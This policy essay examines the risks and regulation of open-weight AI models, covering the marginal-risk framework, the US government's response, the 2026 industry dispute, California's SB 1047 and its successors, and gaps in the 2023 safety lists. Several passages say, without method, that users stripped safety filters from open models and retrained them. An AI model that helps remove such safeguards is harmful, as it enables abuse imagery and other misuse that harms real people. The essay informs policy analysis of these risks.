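In spear-phishing, for example, a criminal sends emails tailored to each victim. The threat might be a small gang with little technical skill that uses a model to write its emails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filters stop 95% of the gang's emails and 2% of the people who receive the rest fall for them.

| | Emails sent per month | Share that pass the filters | Victims |
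|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10,000 | 5% | 10 |
| With a closed model, tricked into helping | 40,000 | 5% | 40 |
| With an open model | 50,000 | 5% | 50 |
| With an open model, after filters improve | 50,000 | 1% | 10 |

The open model adds 40 victims compared with a world without AI, but ten compared with a closed model, because the gang could already get most of what it wanted by tricking a chatbot. If email companies then improve their filters, the harm falls back to its original level. This example assumes that a better-written email is no more likely to pass the filters or fool its reader, and the sixth step should make such assumptions explicit.

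Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to assess seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse. In the phishing study, Julian Hazell, who also co-wrote the paper with Seger, described the threat clearly and gave examples of successful scams. But he hardly considered how well existing filters work, offered no evidence that open models help criminals get past them, and did not examine his assumptions.

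Six of the seven studies were incomplete. A paper on biological weapons did not compare models with what people can find on the internet. Seger and colleagues' discussion of hacking did not identify the attackers or compare open models with closed ones. Only Thiel and colleagues' study of computer-generated images of child sexual abuse covered every step. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a study with gaps may still be correct, but is not enough to show that open models add to the risk.

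They also provisionally assessed two risks. They judged the marginal risk from software that finds security flaws automatically to be low, since attackers had used such tools for decades and defenders could use the new ones too. They considered the risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent to be considerable, because users could retrain an open image model to depict a particular person. This made such images much easier to produce than with Photoshop, and there were already victims.

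The framework is a clear improvement on arguing about openness in general, but it doesn't settle who has to produce the evidence or what to do when half the cells in the table above are empty. The survey statement put the burden on the developer, so missing evidence would be a reason to wait. In practice, people who favour openness have used the framework to put the burden on those who want restrictions, so missing evidence becomes a reason to go ahead.

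### Small additions and permanent releases

Total risk can also grow even when the marginal risk of each release is low. Suppose each new open model makes some kind of attack 5% more common than it was before that release. Every developer could truthfully report that its own model had added little, but after twenty releases the attack would be about 2.65 times as common as at the start (1.05^20). Closed developers can make the same excuse by pointing out that open models already offer whatever their new product does.

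This is a problem with the choice of comparison, and the framework allows a better one. Assessors could compare each model with the world at a fixed date, or set a total level of risk that no release may exceed, much as the British government's thresholds were meant to do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release in tiers, with a model's openness depending on a rigorous assessment of its risks. But a developer who wants to publish has a strong incentive to compare its model with a rival's latest.

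The permanence of an open release is harder to account for in the marginal-risk framework. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of containing a dangerous ability that nobody noticed, and criminals would use that ability to do $100 million of damage a month. The expected damage is $10 million if the model is closed and its developer withdraws it after one month, but $360 million if the model is open and stays useful to criminals for three years. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework does not cover unforeseen risks or provide a way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

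The calculation makes closed models look a little better than they are, because it assumes that developers notice misuse and act on it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) wrote that companies can monitor how people use their closed models "at least, in theory". The permanence of open models also helps science. Companies regularly retire closed models, after which researchers can't repeat experiments that relied on them, but anyone who kept a copy of an open model can still use it.

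### The American government's answer

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to report on open models. In March 2024, nearly 50 organisations and experts, including campaigners against housing discrimination, wrote to the department. According to Mozilla, which organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, they asked it to judge open models by their marginal risk and to focus regulation more on uses of AI than on models.

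The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Department of Commerce, published the report on 30 July 2024. NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or simply promoting them. It recommended that the government not restrict them "at this time", but collect evidence and be ready to respond quickly to specific dangers.

The open-source side had won most of what it wanted, but the NTIA had not concluded that open models were safe. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", and its admission that the report offered little insight into future models. The government therefore decided to let developers publish until somebody showed that release was dangerous, whereas the GovAI panel had wanted developers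 to show that it was safe. The government's policy is reasonable only if someone monitors the risks and can give warning before a dangerous model is released.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI plan set out to encourage open models. Between the order and its revocation, the main American fight over binding rules was about California's SB 1047. In Europe, the AI Act partly exempted open models.

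### OpenAI's release and the Chinese lead

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first such release since GPT-2 in 2019. It had released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared large-scale disinformation, and reported finding no evidence of misuse during that time. For the 2025 models, its staff imitated an attacker by retraining the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed models and other companies' open ones, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what open models could already do.

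OpenAI's testing was close to what everyone had requested. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the effects of hostile retraining, and Kapoor and colleagues wanted a comparison with existing models. The testing also shows that a developer can test an open model seriously and still release it. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and one of its comparisons was with its rivals' latest open models. When each new model is compared with the latest ones, small increases in risk can accumulate.

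Many of those rivals were Chinese. DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025 with a capable open model, and other Chinese companies followed. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models came to dominate open-weight use worldwide. It warns Europeans that adopting them uncritically would replace one dependency with another. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese in October 2026. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, and a US government website used an Alibaba model to search proposed federal regulations.

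American companies that adopted Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's mostly chose them because they were cheap and good enough. Their adoption complicates the case for restricting open models in any one country, since a rule that stopped Meta or OpenAI from releasing models openly would not have stopped DeepSeek. It also weakens the common American argument that openness spreads American technology.

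### The quarrel of July 2026

The dispute resumed when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model in the world. A White House official accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's best model, a technique called distillation. There were reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models.

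On 22 July, Axios wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that the two companies shared a position that set them against researchers, start-ups and supporters of open models. It noted that both stood to gain from closer scrutiny of these models, and that David Sacks and other critics saw a risk of regulatory capture.

Two days later, 25 companies and other organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Mozilla signed again, and Meta, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz, whose employees had signed in 2023, signed as companies. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported on 27 July that both had joined, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout.

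The signatories repeated much of the 2023 case but said more about business. They argued that open weights would let companies run cheap models for routine work and avoid depending on one supplier. They conceded that nobody can control the weights after release, or easily trace modified versions. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Nvidia's part in the statement fits what Widder, West and Whittaker described in 2023. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it can gain when anyone adopts a free model.

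Dario Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wanted limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

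The main disagreement was about who benefits from wide access. Amodei doubted that it would always favour defenders, citing biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even if all goes well. Seger and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2023. Amodei thought tests before release should decide the matter, which is reasonable but incomplete, because a compulsory test also needs a pass mark. Open models may fail whatever their abilities if the mark depends on safeguards that users cannot remove, but many could pass if it depends on what the model can do after retraining, as in OpenAI's assessment.

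### Whether the restrictions came

By late November 2026, the United States had not imposed the restriction on open release that the 2023 signatories feared. It had not banned the publication of open weights, required a licence for it, or blacklisted the Chinese developers. According to SiliconANGLE, the Commerce Department had considered adding several of them to its Entity List in 2025, which would have cut them off from American companies without a licence. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had still not done so by October, though there were bans on government purchases. In November, AsiaOne reported, officials were discussing a rule that would require companies to disclose publicly when they use Chinese models.

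These measures and proposals came more from rivalry with China than from the fear of catastrophe behind the 2023 lists. They also target the use of certain foreign models and would leave American developers free to publish. In 2023, some people worried that safety rules would end open release. That did not happen over the next three years, and they may have helped to prevent it, since the NTIA adopted roughly the position they had lobbied for.

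China could still restrict open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that President Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two. In October the government published draft export controls, which CNAS saw as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights.

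Companies have also held models back without a law requiring it, as Meta did with one model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing" because of the level of risk it reached before safeguards. The essay also warns that national AI projects that had built on Meta's models might have to look elsewhere. Six national projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, had built wholly or partly on Mistral's models.

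Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October 2026. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo. The results in Amazon (2026) give a rough idea of how open and closed models compared.

| Model | Weights | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
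| Ergo | open | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed, older | 69.2 | 6.3 | 55.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | open | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |

The best open models had overtaken the closed ones on DeepSWE but were far behind on the other two tests. Amazon kept the data for its private test out of training, which should make the results harder to inflate, but it was also launching a product, and the tasks came from its own businesses. The gap seems to depend a lot on the task. For anyone worried about misuse, the comparison with GPT-5.5 matters more than the one with the leaders. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on all three tests, and sceptics had cited GPT-5.5 that spring as nearly matching Claude Mythos Preview on some hacking tests. Coding is not the same as hacking, but the results are a good reason to test these open models for hacking ability.

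### Misuse and safeguards

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find security flaws automatically. They estimated that the risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. The first assumption held in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies before anyone else. But the AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, which implies that an open model with similar abilities would arrive between August and December. Many hospitals and small firms take longer than this head start to update their software. The 2024 estimate is therefore out of date, even though nobody has shown how much of the AI-assisted hacking in 2026 depended on open models.

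The evidence for biology is weaker. In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, leading models with some safety filters switched off did not clearly help beginners, so an open model of similar ability probably would not have helped them much either. The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026 or about people with some training.

Safeguards on open models are still easy to remove. The Centre for Future Generations says users can do it "with minimal effort". Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had a reliable way to prevent this, which remains broadly true. The most promising alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, the open-source collective, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The resulting model was much harder to teach the subject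 than models with ordinary safeguards, and it was not noticeably worse at other things. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example through a search tool. Checking training data for such material was one of the nine processes in the British guidance, and unlike monitoring customers or closing their accounts, it works for developers who give their models away. Amodei mentioned another approach, developed by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio, which trains a model in separable parts.

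The best-documented harm from open models is still the sexual imagery that Kapoor and colleagues described in 2024. After Stability AI published its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users quickly bypassed its filters to make pornography, some of it depicting real people. Thiel and colleagues found that most computer-generated images of child abuse came from models in the same family. Tests for weapons or hacking skills would not have flagged Stable Diffusion as dangerous. The harm falls largely on women and children, which is awkward for an alliance between open-source developers and researchers who study harm to vulnerable groups. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to withdraw the underlying models, because many run on a phone or a laptop. They recommended acting against the people who distribute the images and against the versions of the models that users have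 trained to make them.

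## California's SB 1047 and its effect on open models

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. It was the first serious attempt to turn the practices on the 2023 lists into binding law. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for dangerous capabilities, write down how they would manage the risks and, in its later versions, hire outside auditors. Its co-sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. By then legislators had rewritten many of the passages that open-source developers feared, so some of the best-known objections were to wording that was no longer in the bill.

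### What the final bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but only legislators could change the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of the computing power set as the threshold. Like the White House commitments, the bill would have applied to no model then on the market.

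Because computing tends to get cheaper, the cost condition could exempt a model just as dangerous as one the bill covered. A training run that costs $150 million one year might cost $75 million a few years later, and a developer who repeated it then would fall outside the bill. The committee noticed this and thought legislators might one day have to update the figure. The condition weakened the bill as a safety measure, but it strongly protected universities and small firms.

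The bill aimed to prevent very large harms. These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. Other covered models did not count as an alternative source, so a developer could not excuse its model's dangerous answers by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same ones.

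Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, explain how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, and state when the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy.

SB 1047 required the developer to test a model before releasing it, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. The developer could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The bill also protected whistleblowers, whom the 2023 lists had left out.

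Much of this resembles the British guidance of 2023. The main difference is that the British government let each company decide how much risk was acceptable, whereas under SB 1047 a court could overrule the company.

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. A court could also award damages or order the developer to stop. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies with similar models.

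### A start-up fine-tunes an open model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Suppose a company spends $150 million and uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, then publishes the weights. One start-up spends $200,000 fine-tuning it to help engineers maintain power stations. Another spends $30 million and uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to make it much better at programming.

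| | Text of February 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company's tests allow for fine-tuning by others? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company be able to shut down the start-ups' copies? | Unclear | No |
| What does the $200,000 start-up owe? | Very little | Nothing |
| What does the $30 million start-up owe? | Very little | Everything a developer owes |

The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) gave the company two options. It could certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude any hazardous capability, including those that outside experts could bring out by fine-tuning. Otherwise it had to meet a long list of duties, including putting reasonable safeguards in place against anyone using the model, or a model derived from it, to cause critical harm. Every modified copy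 counted as derived, however much extra training it had received. The company therefore remained responsible for the start-up's expensive work, while the start-up mainly had to follow whatever requirements the company passed on.

The original definition of a shutdown covered all copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, insisted that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. Critics thought a developer might have to disable copies worldwide, and both readings were fair. The final text removed the ambiguity by limiting the duty to copies the developer controls.

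SB 1047 made a start-up that fine-tuned another company's model the new developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The original company was then not responsible for the start-up's version, but much smaller changes can make a model dangerous. An Assembly committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), about 65 million times the roughly 200,000 that OpenAI thought enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee that its model would stay safe whatever changes people made below the threshold.

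The final text's definition of a derivative seems to contain a drafting slip. It includes copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Under the literal wording, the $200,000 copy was neither a new model nor a derivative of the old one. The company would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning, because the bill required its tests to allow for any later modification, with no minimum cost.

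If a customer used the first start-up's copy to attack a power grid and did $600 million of damage, the attorney general would have to show that the company had broken one of its duties, perhaps by never testing whether cheap fine-tuning could bring out hacking skills. The penalty for a first violation would be at most $15 million, but damages could be far higher. If the company had tested carefully and found no such skills, it would probably not have to pay either. The company could not use its licence to pass liability to the start-up, because the bill made such terms void, but the start-up could still face an ordinary negligence claim under existing law.

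### The objections and the amended wording

The most famous objection concerned the "kill switch". In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm* (6 August 2024), the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that nobody would build on open models that someone else could turn off. The Assembly committee had already narrowed the shutdown duty in June and promised open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no such switch. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies who supported regulation, made the same point in his reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*. The objection does not hold against the bill's final text. That text did require cloud companies to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, but this would not have affected a start-up doing a little fine-tuning.

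Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) raised a more basic problem in a letter to Wiener on 8 August. They argued that developers of open models cannot control their users, just as a word processor's developer cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. They wanted a clearer definition of the "reasonable assurance" that the bill then required developers to provide. Later that month, legislators replaced that requirement with a duty of reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, and dropped the criminal penalties for perjury. The new standard largely answered the complaint that developers would have to promise something they could not control. The ransom note was a poor comparison, since the bill covered only harm on the scale of a disaster.

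The three organisations also feared that regulators would let the thresholds become outdated and cover small developers. After the amendments, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) welcomed many of the changes but still objected that nothing required the new Board of Frontier Models to relax the thresholds as models proved safe. The final text partly addressed this objection. The agency had to review the threshold number of operations every year, take account of scientific evidence and target models that posed a significant risk, but it did not have to raise the threshold. The board, which had to approve any change, had a seat for someone from the open-source community.

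Some complaints were weak even as criticisms of the version the critics had read. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on 2 August that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but by then the duties for small modifications fell on the original developer. The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a sign that the bill would soon cover start-ups, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model. The firm was right that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and legislators later added the $10 million figure.

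The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 other founding members, had asked for three specific changes in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Legislators granted only one of them, and only in part:

- It asked for a workable version of the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. Legislators abolished the exemption, so every covered model needed a protocol and tests.
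- It wanted developers' duties to stop where their control stopped. This became true of shutdowns and of incidents involving derivatives, but the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risks still took derivatives into account.
- It wanted explicit exceptions for open source, and the final bill had none.

The objection that held up best concerned the liability risk of open-sourcing large models. In a letter of 23 August, after the last major amendments, an industry coalition that included the trade association CCIA (2024) argued that this risk still ruled out such releases. That was an overstatement, because a developer whose tests found nothing dangerous could publish its weights. OpenAI voluntarily ran a similar test in 2025, retraining its open model as an attacker might before releasing it.

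The coalition was closer to the truth about models dangerous enough to fail such a test, since the bill did favour keeping those closed. Filters and monitoring might reduce the risk from a closed model to a reasonable level, but the developer of an open model cannot rely on them, so the same duty might allow a closed release and forbid an open one.

Supporters of SB 1047 thought this duty was right. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports Yoshua Bengio's view that open models can cause irreversible harm that terms of service do nothing to prevent. Seger and colleagues had made much the same case in 2023. If a few future models could help people cause mass casualties, the law should probably take into account that nobody can recall open models once they are released. For anyone who doubts that such dangerous models will exist, the duty adds legal costs and uncertainty for little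 benefit.

Li and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also complained, like the AI ethics critics, that the bill neglected harms such as bias and deepfakes. The bill did not cover those harms, but Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of them. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the 30 days before the veto.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

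OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks such as biological weapons. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. More than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator signed a letter against the bill. Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

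Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then gave the bill measured support. It thought models might allow serious misuse in as little as one to three years. That forecast looks accurate for hacking, since Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview less than two years later, but the evidence is still unclear for biological weapons. Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill too, and Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". An early version had support from labour organisations and some technology companies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

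Wiener responded to critics who called the bill heavy-handed by saying he had rejected requiring a licence to release a model, imposing automatic liability for damage, and letting members of the public sue. Some supporters thought the August amendments conceded too much, especially by limiting what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a system in a risky setting, for important decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would hold large models to strict standards even for trivial tasks.

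The first reason points towards a wider law, which would have covered many more open-source developers. The second resembles the argument that safety depends on where and how people use a model. That argument works well for a hiring tool, but less well for a model that can help someone attack a power grid, because the attacker chooses where and how to use it.

The veto message does not mention open models. Covington & Burling, a law firm, notes that Newsom spoke on 17 September of a possible "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", so he had evidently heard the campaign's objections. Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. Open-source developers helped to defeat the bill, but nobody outside the governor's office can know how much their objections influenced the veto compared with those of the large companies.

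### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same senator, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Newsom had seemed to reject, and its provisions for published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown duty and compulsory audits. It also dropped the $100 million cost test and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*.

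Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must still publish a report on each frontier model, with its release date, intended uses and restrictions. These rules suit well-funded start-ups better than SB 1047 did, since a firm can spend $150 million on a model long before it earns $500 million a year. But because the law has no cost test, cheaper computing will gradually bring more developers under the lighter rules.

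New York legislators passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation.

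Illinois brought back independent audits, one of the provisions that California had dropped. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The company in the example would find these laws much easier to comply with than SB 1047. If it earned $100 million a year, California would require a report on its open model and prompt notice of serious incidents, but New York's framework and reporting duties would not apply. If it earned more than $500 million, it would have to publish a safety framework in both states. In California it could still publish the weights even if its own tests found a dangerous ability, as long as it was honest about the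 risk and followed its own framework. Neither start-up would have any duties under SB 53, because that law applies only to developers that themselves use enough computing power to train a frontier model.

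## What the 2023 lists left out

AI ethics researchers complained that the 2023 lists left out whole topics. Readers can check this against the lists, which consist of 50 survey statements, eight commitments and a 45-page guide. The complaint is largely true of the GovAI survey but much less true of the British guidance. Some opponents of SB 1047 later made a similar complaint, that the bill neglected bias and deepfakes.

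### Sixteen topics and three grades

The table below grades each list on sixteen topics. Most of them come from the critics' complaints, and a few matter more to people who worry about catastrophe. The grades are:

- Absent: the list never names the topic as a harm to prevent or a duty to meet. A word used in another sense does not count, such as "intellectual property" for a company's own model weights.
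- Mentioned: the list names the topic, or a clear part of it, but only as an example, an aside or a general aim.
- Practice: the list asks developers to do something specific about the topic, such as testing, auditing, research or consultation.

The last column concerns the 50 extra practices that survey respondents proposed when Schuett and colleagues asked them what was missing.

| Topic | GovAI survey | White House commitments | UK guidance | Proposed by a respondent? |
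|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Absent | Practice | Practice | No |
| Privacy | Absent | Practice | Practice | Yes |
| Data workers | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Yes |
| Copyright | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Partly |
| Environmental cost | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Yes |
| Market concentration | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | No |
| Redress for people harmed | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Partly |
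| Surveillance | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | No |
| Military use | Absent | Absent | Absent | No |
| Children | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | No |
| AI companions | Absent | Absent | Absent | No |
| Whistleblowers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes |
| Public participation | Absent | Mentioned | Practice | Yes |
| Moral status of AI systems | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes |
| AI-driven AI research | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Yes |
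| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly |

Of the 48 grades, 32 are "absent", 11 are "mentioned" and five are "practice". The survey omits 14 of the 16 topics, the White House commitments omit 12 and the British guidance omits six. A table built from complaints was bound to have many gaps, and the lists would have scored much better on a table of security measures.

Some of the grades are debatable. The survey gets "mentioned" for redress because one statement says that before deploying a powerful model, labs should notify the people it will harm. That is generous, since the statement does not suggest compensating those people or reconsidering the release. Only 20 of the 36 people who answered agreed with it, and eight did not know. The British guidance gets the same grade because it lets customers appeal if a company restricts their access, which does not help people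 harmed by a model they never used. A stricter reader could mark both "absent", while a more generous one might give the guidance credit on concentration of power because it refers to "threats to democracy".

### Bias and privacy

None of the survey's 50 statements mentions bias, and neither do the 50 practices that respondents added. Respondents could suggest any practice, but none proposed testing models for discrimination. The closest suggestion was that labs should improve the diversity of their own staff.

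Two of the original statements were broad enough to include discrimination. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should monitor their systems' impact on society, and 29 wanted a company-wide risk process focused on that impact. A lab that took either statement seriously would probably find some discrimination, but it could also follow all 50 statements without looking for any.

The survey proposed two measures that would reduce users' privacy: monitoring how models are used, and checking customers' identities before letting them use powerful models. Of the 38 people who answered the question about identity checks, 33 agreed. Both measures could help catch someone planning an attack, but they also give a company a record of who asked what. Some participants noticed this conflict. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held while the survey was open, people raised the research question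 of how to monitor use while respecting privacy. A survey respondent also proposed privacy-preserving methods for auditing models.

The UK government's guidance at least dealt directly with the conflict between monitoring for misuse and protecting privacy, though people can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line. The government wanted developers to limit how long they keep usage logs, weigh identity checks against the loss of privacy, and look for names and addresses in training data. It also wanted them to have a procedure for telling the authorities about a user who seemed to be planning grave harm.

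The guidance also treats bias more thoroughly than its reputation suggests. Its reporting channel for flaws would accept complaints that a model discriminates against a protected group, or that a healthcare chatbot gives patients wrong information. Developers would check training data for imbalances and, if they collected more, do so in ways that respected the people missing from it. The UK government referred them to "Datasheets for Datasets", whose lead author is Timnit Gebru, and to a similar proposal by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman for how to document the data. Gebru and Bender are two of the best-known critics of the safety agenda.

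The heading of the seventh White House commitment, which is to prioritise research on risks to society, mentions bias and privacy. The commitments therefore get a "practice" grade, but a weak one, because the White House set no target for the research and a company could do it without changing any product.

### Workers, artists and electricity

The British guidance has only one sentence on data workers: where developers use human feedback to train a model, "the mental wellbeing of moderators may need to be considered". This is relevant to the Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI before it released ChatGPT and complained about the effect on their mental wellbeing. But the sentence does not cover pay, hours or the contractors who often employ such workers.

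The UK government mentions copyright in only part of one sentence, where it suggests that developers understand "any copyright considerations that might apply" before they collect data. The section on reporting matters more to artists and authors. There, the government asks developers to give it a detailed description of their training data, but to remove commercially sensitive details from the public version. The public might still get a general account of the sources, from which a novelist could learn that a model was trained on books, but probably not whether their own were included.

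The guidance lists environmental damage, along with unemployment and threats to democracy, among the things companies "could" consider when they assess risks. The White House commitments mention climate change only as a problem that AI might help solve. A company can therefore take credit under the eighth commitment for supporting climate research without disclosing how much electricity its models use.

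Survey respondents noticed these gaps. Separate suggestions were that labs disclose the data and labour practices behind their powerful models, and that they disclose the models' environmental impact. Others concerned citizens' assemblies on acceptable risk, feedback from affected communities, and openness about where training data comes from. One respondent also proposed that labs keep a realistic way to switch from AGI to narrower systems if AGI could not be made safe, which is close to what Gebru and Torres wanted.

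Almost all of these suggestions came from a single respondent each, and nobody else rated them, so they don't show how many people would have agreed. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their 50 statements were not comprehensive and say they had to keep the survey short. That is a fair reason not to add 50 more, but one extra statement about labour would have taken each respondent about 15 seconds. The paper recommends that later studies test the suggestions and also survey the public.

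### Gaps that matter for catastrophe

People who worry mainly about catastrophe also have reason to criticise the lists. The clearest example is that none of the three includes protection for employees who report a danger, even though employees are often the first to know that a test went badly or that managers ignored the result. All three lists treat employees as a security risk. The White House commitments call for programmes to detect insider threats, the survey proposes background checks, and the British guidance recommends monitoring staff for personal problems that might affect their work.

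The UK government's guidance would have given independent academics more protection than a company's own safety engineers. The government wanted legal protection for security researchers who report flaws, and it did not want developers to deny researchers access because they had been critical.

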